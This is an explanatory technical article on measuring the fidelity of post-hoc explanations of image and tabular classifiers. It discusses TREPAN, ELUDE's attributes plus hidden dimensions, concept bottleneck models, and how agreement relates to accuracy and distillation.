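# Fraction of a Model's Outputs Explained: Measuring Post-hoc Explanations Against the Number of Concepts They Use

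## What it means to explain a share of a model's outputs

The fraction of a model's outputs explained, or *fidelity*, measures how often a simple description of a machine-learning model gives the same output as the model itself. Researchers use it to score post-hoc explanations, which are descriptions built after training, without changing the model. A neural network that sorts photographs combines its inputs through millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it labelled a particular photograph "kitchen". A short list of weighted properties (a sink counts towards "kitchen", sky counts against it) is easy to read, but it may not always give the same label as the network. Fidelity is the most direct check of how far the two agree, but it means little without a measure of the description's size.

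### Models, concepts and surrogates

An image classifier F takes an image x and outputs one label F(x) from a fixed set, such as "indoor" and "outdoor". In this literature, a *black-box model* is a trained model of this kind, treated as a function from inputs to outputs. All the layers before the final one turn the image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and the space of such lists is the model's *feature space*. For each label, the final layer multiplies every number in the list by a fixed weight and adds up the products, and the model outputs the label with the highest total. This last step is already a weighted sum, but it is unreadable because the quantities in the sum have no names.

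An explanation by concepts is also a weighted sum, but of different quantities. A *concept* is a property of an input that a person can name or recognise, such as "contains a bed". A concept that people have annotated in a dataset is also called an *attribute*, and its value is 1 if the image has the property and 0 if it does not. The explanation consists of one weight for each pair of concept and label.

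Few training sets have those concept labels, so researchers fit and score the explanation on a *probe dataset*, a set of labelled inputs that usually differs from the model's own training data. For example, *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a method for explaining image classifiers, explained a model trained on one collection of scene photographs using object labels from another.

The last ingredient is the *surrogate* E, the simpler function that turns an explanation into a predicted output. For a weighted sum of concepts, E adds up the weights of the concepts present and outputs the highest-scoring label. Other kinds of explanation must first be converted into predictions. A heat map over the pixels of a photograph, for example, marks the regions that mattered but doesn't give a label. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*,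 provide a conversion for models of tabular data. They read each feature's effect off the explanation, add the effects up, and measure how well the total reproduces the model's outputs on unseen data. They fit only a constant offset, because a flexible learner placed between the explanation and the score could recover information that the explanation never contained. Concept explanations, in contrast, usually have weights fitted to the model's outputs, so their fidelity measures how well a given vocabulary of concepts can reproduce those outputs when the weights are chosen well.

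### Counting the matches

For N inputs x₁, …, x_N in the probe dataset, the definition is

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[E(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The correct label of the image appears nowhere in it. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes fidelity as a score computed like accuracy, with the black box's outcome in the place of the truth. A surrogate therefore gains credit for reproducing the model's mistakes and loses credit for correcting them. Accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth, is a rival measure with a different purpose.

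A small invented case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose F labels photographs "indoor" or "outdoor", and the explanation uses two concepts, sky and furniture. With only two labels a single score is enough:

score = 2 × sky − 2 × furniture − 1

The surrogate outputs "outdoor" when the score is above zero and "indoor" otherwise, which amounts to the rule "outdoor if there is sky and no furniture".

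| Image | Sky | Furniture | Score | Surrogate E | Model F | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 1 | 0 | 1 | outdoor | outdoor | yes |
| Mountain | 1 | 0 | 1 | outdoor | outdoor | yes |
| Street | 1 | 0 | 1 | outdoor | outdoor | yes |
| Bedroom | 0 | 1 | −3 | indoor | indoor | yes |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | −3 | indoor | indoor | yes |
| Office with a large window | 1 | 1 | −1 | indoor | indoor | yes |
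| Empty corridor | 0 | 0 | −1 | indoor | indoor | yes |
| Greenhouse | 1 | 0 | 1 | outdoor | outdoor | yes |
| Forest under a closed canopy | 0 | 0 | −1 | indoor | outdoor | no |
| Hotel lobby with a glass wall | 1 | 1 | −1 | indoor | outdoor | no |

The surrogate matches the model on eight of the ten outputs, so fidelity is 80%. The greenhouse is indoors, and the model and surrogate both get it wrong, but it counts as a match because they agree. The lobby is also indoors, and it counts as a mismatch because the surrogate gets it right and the model gets it wrong.

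The 80% depends on these ten images as well as on the rule. If the beach, the mountain and the street were replaced with three more closed forests that the model labels "outdoor", the same two weights and constant would score 50%. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), which fits trees to language models of the BERT family, defines two measures. Fidelity is the share of a given set of examples on which the explanation and the model agree, and "probabilistic fidelity" is the probability that they agree on an input drawn from a stated distribution. A percentage from a probe dataset estimates probabilistic fidelity only if the probe images resemble a random draw from that distribution.

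Other versions of the formula replace the match count with a different measure. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, put a general performance measure L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ)) inside the sum, where B is the black box, and use accuracy, mean error or a ranking score for L. For models that output a number instead of a label, Selbæk and Hammer use R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. All of these measures compare one set of outputs with another, regardless of how the model arrived at them. *Faithfulness* is the stronger property that an explanation reflects how the model computes its output, although many papers use the word interchangeably with *fidelity*.

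### One rule for everything, or one rule per case

The sky-and-furniture rule is a *global* explanation because it applies to every input. A *local* explanation covers only inputs close to one case. LIME, one of the best-known local methods, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear classifier to the results. The fidelity formula is the same, except that the sum runs over a neighbourhood of the case instead of a whole dataset. High fidelity is easier to achieve locally, since a complicated boundary between two labels can look almost straight from close by, but it gives no reason to trust the rule on inputs further away.

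Both kinds are post-hoc. An alternative is to build a model that people can read in the first place, such as a short list of if-then rules. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, call such methods explainable by design. Fidelity does not apply to them, because the model is its own explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use only models of this kind. One of Rudin's reasons is that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases fall in the 10% has no good reason to trust it in any particular case. This argument is strong for a single bail decision but weaker when the aim is to describe the general behaviour of a model already in use,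 because a rule that holds nine times in ten is still a finding, provided people read it as a summary.

### Trees fitted to networks

The practice goes back to work on *rule extraction* in the 1990s, when neural networks had begun to outperform readable models on some tasks and researchers wanted to extract readable rules from them. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that fits a decision tree to a trained network. A decision tree classifies an input by testing conditions one after another, and each outcome leads to another test or to a label.

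TREPAN replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's own. It grows the tree one node at a time, expanding the node that could most improve the tree's agreement with the network. A node's priority is the fraction of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the fraction of those on which the tree and network disagree. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, has priority 0.04. A node that 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, has priority 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. Ordinary tree-building runs short of data in the lower branches because few training examples reach them. TREPAN generates artificial examples that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a node and runs the network on them, so that it considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing a test. The method needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible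 Models from Trained Neural Networks*, later applied it to ensembles of networks and to a network that controlled elevators.

Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which tree and network agree, and they reported the size of the tree as well. They had no good way to measure comprehensibility directly, so they let size stand in for it, and they capped every tree at 15 internal nodes, meaning 15 tests. The results are averages over repeated splits of the data:

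| Task | Fidelity | Tests in the tree | Symbols in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Congressional voting | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Promoter DNA | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |

The last column is larger because one TREPAN test can list several conditions and pass when at least a set number of them hold. For heart disease, about a dozen tests reproduced the network's diagnosis for 94% of patients. The networks were small by later standards, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units.

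Papers still report the same two figures thirty years later. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), which presents a tool for querying decision trees, approximates an XGBoost model with a single surrogate tree. The XGBoost model adds up the outputs of many small trees to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The surrogate has depth 3, so each prediction takes at most three tests. It agrees with the XGBoost model on 92.1% of held-out data. State et al. add that a deeper tree would agree more often but produce more complicated rules.

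State and colleagues also compared global with local surrogate trees, all of depth 3, on five datasets. The local trees had higher fidelity on four. On a German credit dataset, fidelity rose from 76.7% for the global tree to 95.2% for the local ones, while on another credit dataset it fell from 98.3% to 87.4%. High local fidelity can be misleading, because if the model gives every point in a neighbourhood the same label, a tree can match it perfectly by always giving that label. For about a third of the German credit cases, the tool could not produce any rule leading to the opposite outcome, which State and colleagues attributed to neighbourhoods too narrow to reach the boundary between the two labels.

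Each of the two figures has a large literature. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorted the evaluation measures in 362 publications into 41 groups. The group for how well a surrogate's outputs agree with those of the model draws on 34 publications, and the group for the size of an explanation draws on 51. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, keeps an online catalogue for the review. Its entries for the agreement measure date from 1995 to 2024, with work by Craven and Shavlik among the earliest.

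### Why the percentage needs a companion

The fidelity formula allows E to be F itself. If the explanation is an exact copy of the network, every term in the sum is 1 and fidelity is 100%, but the copy is as opaque as the original. Testing on held-out inputs catches a surrogate that has merely memorised the model's outputs on the probe dataset, but it does not rule out a copy, which agrees with the original on every input.

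Something similar can happen by accident. Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted to supplement their named attributes with directions from the model's feature space, to cover what the attributes missed. They point out that an unrestricted fit could reuse the model's final layer and ignore the attributes. Directions that an explanation uses but that have no human name are called *hidden dimensions*, and they raise fidelity easily because they are parts of the model.

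Rudin also considers this limit, arguing that an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and that if people could read it, nobody would need the black box. Useful post-hoc explanations fall somewhere short of complete faithfulness, and the percentage alone cannot show where. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge this problem with their own score, since an explanation that scattered its content across forty features would score well but be useless in practice. The remedy is to report the number of concepts and hidden dimensions used alongside the percentage. For the ten photographs, that gives 80% with two concepts and no hidden dimensions, and for the copy, 100% with no concepts and every dimension of the feature space.

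## ELUDE: explaining classifiers with named attributes and a few hidden dimensions

ELUDE, a method by Ramaswamy and colleagues, explains as much of a model as it can with named attributes alone, then looks for a small set of hidden dimensions that accounts for most of the rest. For the models they explain, they report the fraction of outputs explained, the number of attributes used, and the number of hidden dimensions added. On scene and bird classifiers, attributes alone explained between 26.6% and 95.7% of the outputs.

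### Fitting the attributes first

ELUDE needs a trained image classifier and a set of probe images on which people have marked K attributes as present or absent. For an image x, A(x) is the list of its K attribute values (one for present, zero for absent), f(x) is the list of features just before the model's final layer, and ŷ is the label the model outputs.

The first step finds W_A, a table with one weight for each pair of attribute and label, by minimising

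Σ CrossEntropy(ŷᵢ, W_Aᵀ A(xᵢ)) + λ ‖W_A‖₁

The cross-entropy penalty grows as the surrogate's score for the model's label falls relative to its scores for the other labels. ‖W_A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Penalizing this sum with strength λ drives many weights to exactly zero, which shortens the list of attributes.

The second step freezes W_A and finds two more tables, U and V, by minimising

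Σ CrossEntropy(ŷᵢ, W_Aᵀ A(xᵢ) + (UᵀV)ᵀ f(xᵢ))

U turns the features into r numbers, the hidden dimensions, and V gives each one a weight for every label. The researcher sets the rank r in advance.

The order matters because, in a joint fit, the second term could copy the model's final layer and leave every attribute weight at zero. When the attributes are fitted first, the features can only add to what the attributes have already explained. Information shared by an attribute and a feature is therefore counted as explained by the attribute.

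Fitting W_A first and then freezing it protects the attributes' share of the explanation, but an unrestricted second term could still copy the model's final layer, multiplied by a number large enough to outweigh the attributes. ELUDE therefore also limits the second term's rank, which keeps the remainder small enough to study.

Later work on a related kind of model shows how much the credit given to named concepts depends on the fitting procedure. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, studied networks that predict from named concepts plus a "sidechannel" of unnamed numbers. They trained two versions of a classifier that judges whether a face is young, one for accuracy alone and one with a penalty for relying on the sidechannel. The two versions' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but the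 first put many of its largest weights on unnamed numbers, while the second put them on concepts such as gray hair. Debot and Marra score such models by the share of predictions that stay the same when the sidechannel is replaced with something independent of the input. This score is similar to ELUDE's attribute-only fidelity, but it applies to models whose concepts are built in.

Two other choices make ELUDE's explanations easier to read, but also make it easier for them to pass or fail its test for the wrong reasons. ELUDE matches only the model's final label, not the scores behind it, and it uses people's yes-or-no annotations of whether, say, a bed is present instead of the model's own estimate. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by four of the five ELUDE authors, classes this combination as the most understandable of the six it tests and the least demanding in how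 closely the explanation must follow the model. With human annotations, there is a risk that an attribute enters the explanation even if the network is bad at recognising it. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) found that many concepts in such explanations are harder for a model to learn than the classes they are meant to explain.

### A hidden dimension in numbers

An invented case with four features and three labels shows what the low-rank term does. Without a limit on rank, the second step could choose all twelve weights freely. At rank 1 it chooses four numbers for U and three for V, and multiplication gives the rest. Suppose U = (1, 0, 2, −1) and V = (−1, 0, 2). Then UᵀV is

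| | Town | Forest | Historical site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature 4 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Every row is a multiple of V, which is what it means for the table to have rank 1.

A photograph of a castle and one of a suburban street might both contain a building and some grass. Their attributes are then identical, so the first step gives each a score of 4 for town, 1 for forest and 2 for historical site. But the model labels the castle "historical site" and the street "town". If the castle's features are (2, 5, 1, 1), its hidden value is 1×2 + 0×5 + 2×1 − 1×1 = 3. If the street's features are (0, 3, 1, 2), its hidden value is 0.

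| Photograph | Scores from attributes | Hidden value | Added scores | Total | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 4, 1, 2 | 3 | −3, 0, 6 | 1, 1, 8 | historical site |
| Street | 4, 1, 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 1, 2 | town |

No choice of attribute weights could separate these two images, but one hidden dimension separates them. A rank of 2 would give every image a second hidden value with its own set of label weights. In a real network, each hidden value combines far more features. ResNet-18, the image classifier in most of the ELUDE experiments, has 512 features.

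### Scene classifiers with 2, 16 and 365 classes

In the scene experiments, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. They took the probe images and their object labels from ADE20k, using 11,839 images to fit the explanations, 3,947 to choose settings such as λ, and 3,947 to measure fidelity. For the two simpler classifiers, they used the 112 objects and object parts that appear in at least 150 of the fitting images.

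The ELUDE paper tests the same network at three levels of detail: two groups of scenes (indoor and outdoor), 16 groups such as "home/hotel" and "workplace", and all 365 classes. The ceiling is the fidelity of a linear layer fitted to all the features on the same ADE20k images.

| Classes | Attributes used | Hidden dimensions | Outputs explained | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 95.7% | 97.7% |
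| 16 | 29 | 0 | 46.2% | 78.0% |
| 16 | 29 | 4 | over 70% | 78.0% |
| 16 | 29 | 8 | over 75% | 78.0% |

The indoor–outdoor explanation uses six attributes. Sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44) and building (+0.87) count towards "outdoor", while floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61) count towards "indoor". A living room with floor, walls and ceiling in view and sky visible through the window scores 2.14 − 1.59 − 1.32 − 0.61 = −1.38 before the constant term, so these weights still point to "indoor".

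With 16 classes, the attribute weights remain sensible. A shelf or a person counts towards "shopping-dining", and sky counts against it. But the attributes alone reproduce fewer than half of the model's outputs, and the share varies widely between classes. The full 365-class model needs a larger hidden part. With 660 attributes, the explanation reproduces more than 65% of that model's outputs when the hidden part has rank 32, and more than 70% at rank 64.

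The pattern fits the paper's claim that attributes explain less of a model as the model's task becomes more detailed. The comparison is fairly well controlled, since the underlying network and probe images are the same in the 2-class and 16-class tests. But it does not show that the network relies less on objects when it makes finer distinctions, because finer labels also require finer attributes. A list of common objects that separates indoors from outdoors is little help in telling one kind of public building from another.

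Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest and lowest values on each hidden dimension to find out what it represents. At ranks 1 and 2 they saw no clear theme. At rank 4, one dimension was highest for castle-like buildings, and another was lowest for people eating. At rank 8 they found shop windows and golf courses. They suggest labelling such themes and adding them to the attributes, which would reduce the rank needed.

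ELUDE also includes heat maps of the image regions that affected the outputs. On average, heat maps for the hidden part overlapped less with the labelled objects than those for the full model (6.5% against 8.8%). The exceptions were mostly backgrounds such as wall, sky and floor. This is mild evidence that the hidden part picks up something other than the named objects, as intended. The themes given to the hidden dimensions, such as "castle-like", are guesses from a few images with extreme values, and nobody tested whether they describe the dimensions' values on ordinary photographs.

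### How many hidden dimensions to allow

Too low a rank leaves outputs unexplained and can force several themes into one dimension. Too high a rank leaves more dimensions to interpret. ELUDE comes with a rule of thumb for choosing it:

r ≈ r_all − r_A

Here r_all is the smallest rank at which the features alone can mimic the model, and r_A is the number of attributes with non-zero weights. If the model's decision depends on r_all separate quantities and the attributes supply r_A of them, r_all − r_A remain. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the penalty on weights discourages redundant attributes, so each attribute can count as one quantity. In practice they round to a nearby power of 2.

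For the 16-class model, r_all was 32 and r_A was 29, so the rule suggested a rank of 3. The results instead settled near a rank of 8, both overall and for the individual classes. The paper's explanation is that the 29 attributes don't cover all 16 classes, so the neglected classes need extra information.

The rule has a more basic problem, because r_all should be at most 16. A table that turns 512 features into scores for 16 labels has only 16 columns, so its rank cannot exceed 16, and the features alone never need more hidden dimensions than that to do everything a linear layer can do. The measured 32 probably reflects how easily the fit trained at different sizes. With 16 in its place, the rule gives −13. Subtraction would be a poor guide even with the right r_all, since it assumes that each attribute replaces a whole dimension, and these 29 attributes together explain less than half of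 the outputs. A better method is to plot fidelity against rank and stop where the curve flattens, which is effectively how the researchers arrived at 8.

The 8 dimensions are far fewer than the 512 original features, but still half of the 16 that would be enough without any attributes.

### Bird classifiers and concept bottlenecks

The bird experiments apply ELUDE to a *concept bottleneck model*, a type of model designed to be explained by attributes. It first predicts the values of a fixed list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the label from those values alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built such models to grade knee x-rays and identify birds. A user can correct a concept, for instance by marking a bone spur as absent from an x-ray, and see how the output changes.

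Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

- *Independent* training teaches the second stage from the true concept labels, although it will receive predicted ones in use.
- *Sequential* training teaches the first stage, then teaches the second from the first stage's predictions.
- *Joint* training teaches both at once, minimising the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts.

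The joint model misidentified 19.9% of birds in photographs of 200 species, compared with about 24% for the other two models and 17.5% for an ordinary network without concept training. Joint training does better than the other two because it can adjust the concept values to suit the final task, but this also means the values may no longer match the concepts they are named after.

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a jointly trained bird model with 112 attributes, mostly colours and shapes of body parts. They fitted and tested the explanation on 5,794 photographs not used to train the model. The attributes alone explained 29.4% of the model's outputs, and adding 8 hidden dimensions raised this above 80%. The paper's introduction gives 16 dimensions for this model, but its results section and appendix both give 8. For an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same birds, the attributes explained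 26.6% of outputs, and 32 hidden dimensions were needed to pass 80%.

The 29.4% is surprising because the bottleneck model's last stage is a weighted sum of 112 attribute scores, which by definition reproduces 100% of the model's outputs. ELUDE also uses a weighted sum of attributes, but it replaces the model's scores with human yes-or-no labels, and this substitution removes most of the match.

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's continuous scores. A score can distinguish a faintly red wing from a bright red one, or carry information unrelated to the wing, which is called *leakage*. They cite a test by Koh and colleagues, who squeezed the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1 and saw the error rise from 19.9% to 22.4%. That change is small, and probabilities are still continuous, so the test gives little reason to expect a fall to 29.4%. The leakage explanation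 has better support from another finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues: on average, only two of the ten attributes with the largest weights for a species in ELUDE's explanation were also among the ten largest in the bottleneck model's own last stage.

The human labels are probably a larger part of the problem. The original annotations come from one crowdworker per photograph and contain many errors, so Koh and colleagues trained their model on a cleaned version. In that version, if more than half of the photographs of crows were marked as having black wings, all of them were labeled that way. The model therefore learned the typical attributes of each species, while ELUDE's method calls for labels for each individual image.

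Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the two sets of labels on this dataset agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. The labels differ sometimes because the photograph doesn't show the relevant body part, and sometimes because the majority vote erases a real difference, such as that between males and females. The researchers then trained classifiers to identify the species from the true per-image labels, without the photograph. A linear classifier was right about 32.5% of the time, and their best classifier, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time.

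If correct per-image labels identify the species only about a third of the time, they cannot do much better at predicting the output of a model that usually names the right species. The 29.4% fidelity is then mostly a result of the annotations, and is weak evidence of how far the model relies on attributes. Species-level labels would instead have made fidelity misleadingly high. Each species has a unique list of attributes, so a surrogate could have identified the species from its list and matched the model almost whenever the model was right.

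The audit also helps test another possible cause, the restriction to weighted sums. Debot and Marra point out that a weighted sum cannot express some simple rules, such as "one of these two concepts but not both", so a surrogate can fail even when the concepts contain all the information it needs. For the birds, replacing the linear classifier with a neural network gained only five points, so this restriction accounts for little of the shortfall.

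Ramaswamy and colleagues take the gap between 29.4% and 26.6% as a sign that the bottleneck model relies more on attributes than the ordinary network does. Their test set held about 1,160 images, so the gap is roughly 32 images and could be due to chance. The ranks differ more, 8 against 32, but the bottleneck model's hidden dimensions come from a layer of 112 numbers and the ResNet's from a layer of 512, so the bottleneck model had less to compress. Koh and colleagues provide better evidence that the two networks differ. They used linear classifiers to read the attributes off an ordinary bird network, and these got 9.3% of attribute labels wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

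The hidden dimensions of the bottleneck model are also less like concepts than those of the scene models. At rank 4, one was highest for roadrunners and lowest for scissor-tailed flycatchers, and another was lowest for rock wrens. The attribute-only explanation had never correctly predicted any of these species. A dimension that singles out one or two species raises fidelity, but it restates the model's label without explaining it.

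### One subspace for several models

People often take a trained network, keep its features, and fit a new final layer for each new task. If one set of hidden dimensions could serve all these models, researchers would have to interpret those dimensions only once. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by splitting the 365-class scene model into 16 smaller ones, each choosing among the scenes within one group. They dropped two that gave almost every ADE20k image the same label. They gave each of the remaining 14 its own attribute weights W_A and its own V, and varied where U came from.

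A U fitted to each model separately worked best. The U from the earlier 16-class explanation did worse, but much better than randomly chosen directions, even though it was fitted without the fine-grained labels. In a second test, the researchers fitted a shared U on some of the 14 models and measured fidelity on the others. A rank-64 U fitted on three models explained as much as a rank-16 U fitted on all 14.

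So the hidden dimensions do transfer, but at about four times the rank, which is a considerable drawback because a low rank is meant to leave little to interpret. The test also favored transfer, because all 14 models came from a single network trained on all 365 scenes at once, so its features already suited every task. Random directions are an easy baseline too. The directions along which the features vary most would be a harder one, and they can be found without any explanation.

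### Comparison with Interpretable Basis Decomposition

ELUDE's closest predecessor also splits a model into a named part and a remainder, but it divides the model's weights instead of imitating its outputs. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, start from the final layer, where each class k has a list of weights w_k on the features. They then train a linear detector for each of 660 concepts, using images in which people have outlined the objects. Each detector gives a direction q in the same feature space, and the method writes

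w_k = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + s_n q_n + r

where the s values are positive numbers and r is the residual, the part that the chosen concepts cannot supply. It picks concepts one at a time, always adding the one that shrinks the residual most. For one photograph of a living room, wall contributed 24.8% of the score, sofa 9.3%, table 6.25% and the unlabelled residual 40.2%.

With the residual included, the decomposition's terms add up exactly to the model's score, whereas ELUDE's surrogate only approximates the model. The decomposition also detects each concept using the network's own features, so a concept that the network cannot represent is unlikely to contribute much. However, it needs training images with the objects outlined, while ELUDE needs only a list of what is present in each image.

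ELUDE's main advantage is that it represents the remainder with a few dimensions that all the classes share. The residual r, in contrast, is a separate list of weights for each class, with one weight per feature, so 365 classes need 365 lists. ELUDE also allows negative weights, on the grounds that they let attributes explain more of the model. Zhou and colleagues exclude them because people find the absence of a concept harder to understand.

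Ramaswamy and colleagues listed each method's six most important attributes for six randomly chosen scenes. Only eight of the 36 attributes match, which is weak support for their conclusion that the two methods tend to agree. Both lists for an indoor movie theatre include silver screen, stage and seat, but the lists for an embassy have nothing in common. Negative weights partly explain the mismatch. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the older method's optimisation with and without the positive-only rule, and the two sets of chosen concepts generally did not overlap.

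The headline percentages of the two methods measure different things and are easy to confuse. For a ResNet-50 scene classifier, Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9%, so most of the network's behaviour lies outside the 660 concepts. A footnote in the ELUDE paper mistakenly cites this figure as the share explained. The 65.9% measures the size of a remainder, while ELUDE's 46.2% and 75% count matching outputs, so the figures cannot be compared. A decomposition may favour the model's label on most images despite a large residual, or miss it when two labels have nearly equal scores even though the residual is small.

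## How matching predictions differs from accuracy, completeness and matching scores

Papers on explanation report several measures that resemble fidelity but differ from it. Accuracy compares a surrogate's labels with the true labels. A completeness score measures how much of the model's accuracy remains when only the concepts are available. Score errors compare the scores used to choose the label, for every class, and reconstruction errors compare activations inside the network. A method can do well on any of these measures and still have poor fidelity, and the reverse also happens.

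### How far two accuracies fix the agreement

In a task with two labels, let the model be right on a share a of the inputs and the surrogate on a share b. Call the share on which both are right p. The four possible outcomes then have these shares:

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | p | a − p |
| Model wrong | b − p | 1 − a − b + p |

With two labels there is only one way to be wrong, so the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Adding those two cells gives

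fidelity = 1 − a − b + 2p

The accuracies do not determine p, but they limit it. It cannot exceed the smaller of a and b, and it cannot fall below zero or below a + b − 1, because then a cell of the table would be negative. Putting these extremes into the formula gives

|a + b − 1| ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of cases. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A surrogate can therefore be as accurate as the model and still give no information about which mistakes the model makes.

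Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) give the same limits in *Beyond accuracy*, which compares the errors of people and image classifiers. They count how often two observers are both right or both wrong, which equals label agreement only when there are two labels. With more labels, two classifiers can both be wrong but choose different labels. The upper limit on label agreement still holds, but the lower limit becomes a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative. Two classifiers that are each 40% accurate must agree on at least 20% of cases when there are two labels, but need not agree on any when there are three.

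Because of these limits, fidelity can be high or low for reasons unrelated to copying. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studies distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The paper gives the example of three independently trained classifiers with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of cases. The middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70%, although it copied nothing. To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues train a second student in the same way from a different teacher. If the second student agrees with the original teacher as often as the first does, the first student's agreement comes from general competence at the task.

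The upper limit also affects scores that subtract the agreement expected by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that such a score cannot be high when the two accuracies are far apart.

### Copying a model and predicting the truth

In one experiment, Stanton and colleagues produced high fidelity without high accuracy. They trained a small network, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits from only 200 images, and it was about 85% accurate. An identical network, the student, then learned from the teacher's outputs on a far larger set of images. The student matched the teacher on over 99% of test images but was no more accurate, because it also reproduced the teacher's mistakes.

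With a larger network and photographs in 100 classes, fidelity and accuracy moved in opposite directions. The student began more accurate than its teacher. As the researchers added artificial images to the student's training set, it matched the teacher more often and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. A student can be more accurate than its teacher only if some of their predictions differ. But when the teacher was a group of three networks, closer copying slightly raised the student's accuracy.

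Results from 2025 are also mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, students that agreed more with the teacher gained more accuracy from distillation, although agreement was always below 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no statistically significant link between agreement and the student's performance in language models.

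Readers of an explanation may assume that a surrogate which copies a good model must also be a good description of the data. Eshbaugh (2025, revised 2026), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this assumption on networks that output a number. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a neural network, fitted a linear model directly to the data, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The measure of fidelity is

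λ = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

where f is the network, g is the surrogate and E is the average over inputs. This is R² with the network's outputs in the place of the truth. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always outputs the network's average scores 0. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the results were:

| | R² against the network | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|---|
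| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | – | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, but it predicted costs worse than a linear model fitted directly to the costs without using the network. On the data used for fitting, no linear rule can predict costs better than the one fitted to them, so a linear model fitted to anything else, including the network's outputs, can at best match it.

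The size of the shortfall is harder to explain. If both linear rules were exact best fits on the same people, a gap of 0.11 would mean that most of the network's error (1 − 0.87 = 0.13) was a linear function of the inputs. A well-trained network should not leave an error that a simple correction could have removed. Part of the gap probably comes from this particular network or from differences between the fitting and test data, so 0.67 is a poor guide to how large the shortfall from copying usually is.

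Eshbaugh's experiment on California house prices shows that fidelity and accuracy need not change together. The network learned from homes in the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and among the tenth of homes with the highest incomes, although the network was unreliable on the high-income homes, which were outside its training range. Its typical error rose from 0.519 in the middle range to 0.927 among those homes. The surrogate's error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller among the high-income homes. Among the lowest incomes, fidelity dropped to 0.289, while the network's error barely changed from the middle range, at 0.548.

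### Completeness counts correct labels

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call a set of concepts complete if the concepts alone carry enough information to do the model's task. To measure this, they split the network f into early layers, which turn an image x into activations, and the remaining layers, h, which turn activations into a label. Each concept is a direction in activation space. For each patch of the image, they calculate how far the activations point in each concept's direction, set values below a threshold to zero, and rescale the rest. The resulting list of concept scores is v(x).

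A learned map g then converts the concept scores back into activations, and h, unchanged, produces a label from them. With y as the true label, the completeness score is

completeness = (max over g of P[h(g(v(x))) = y] − a_r) / (P[f(x) = y] − a_r)

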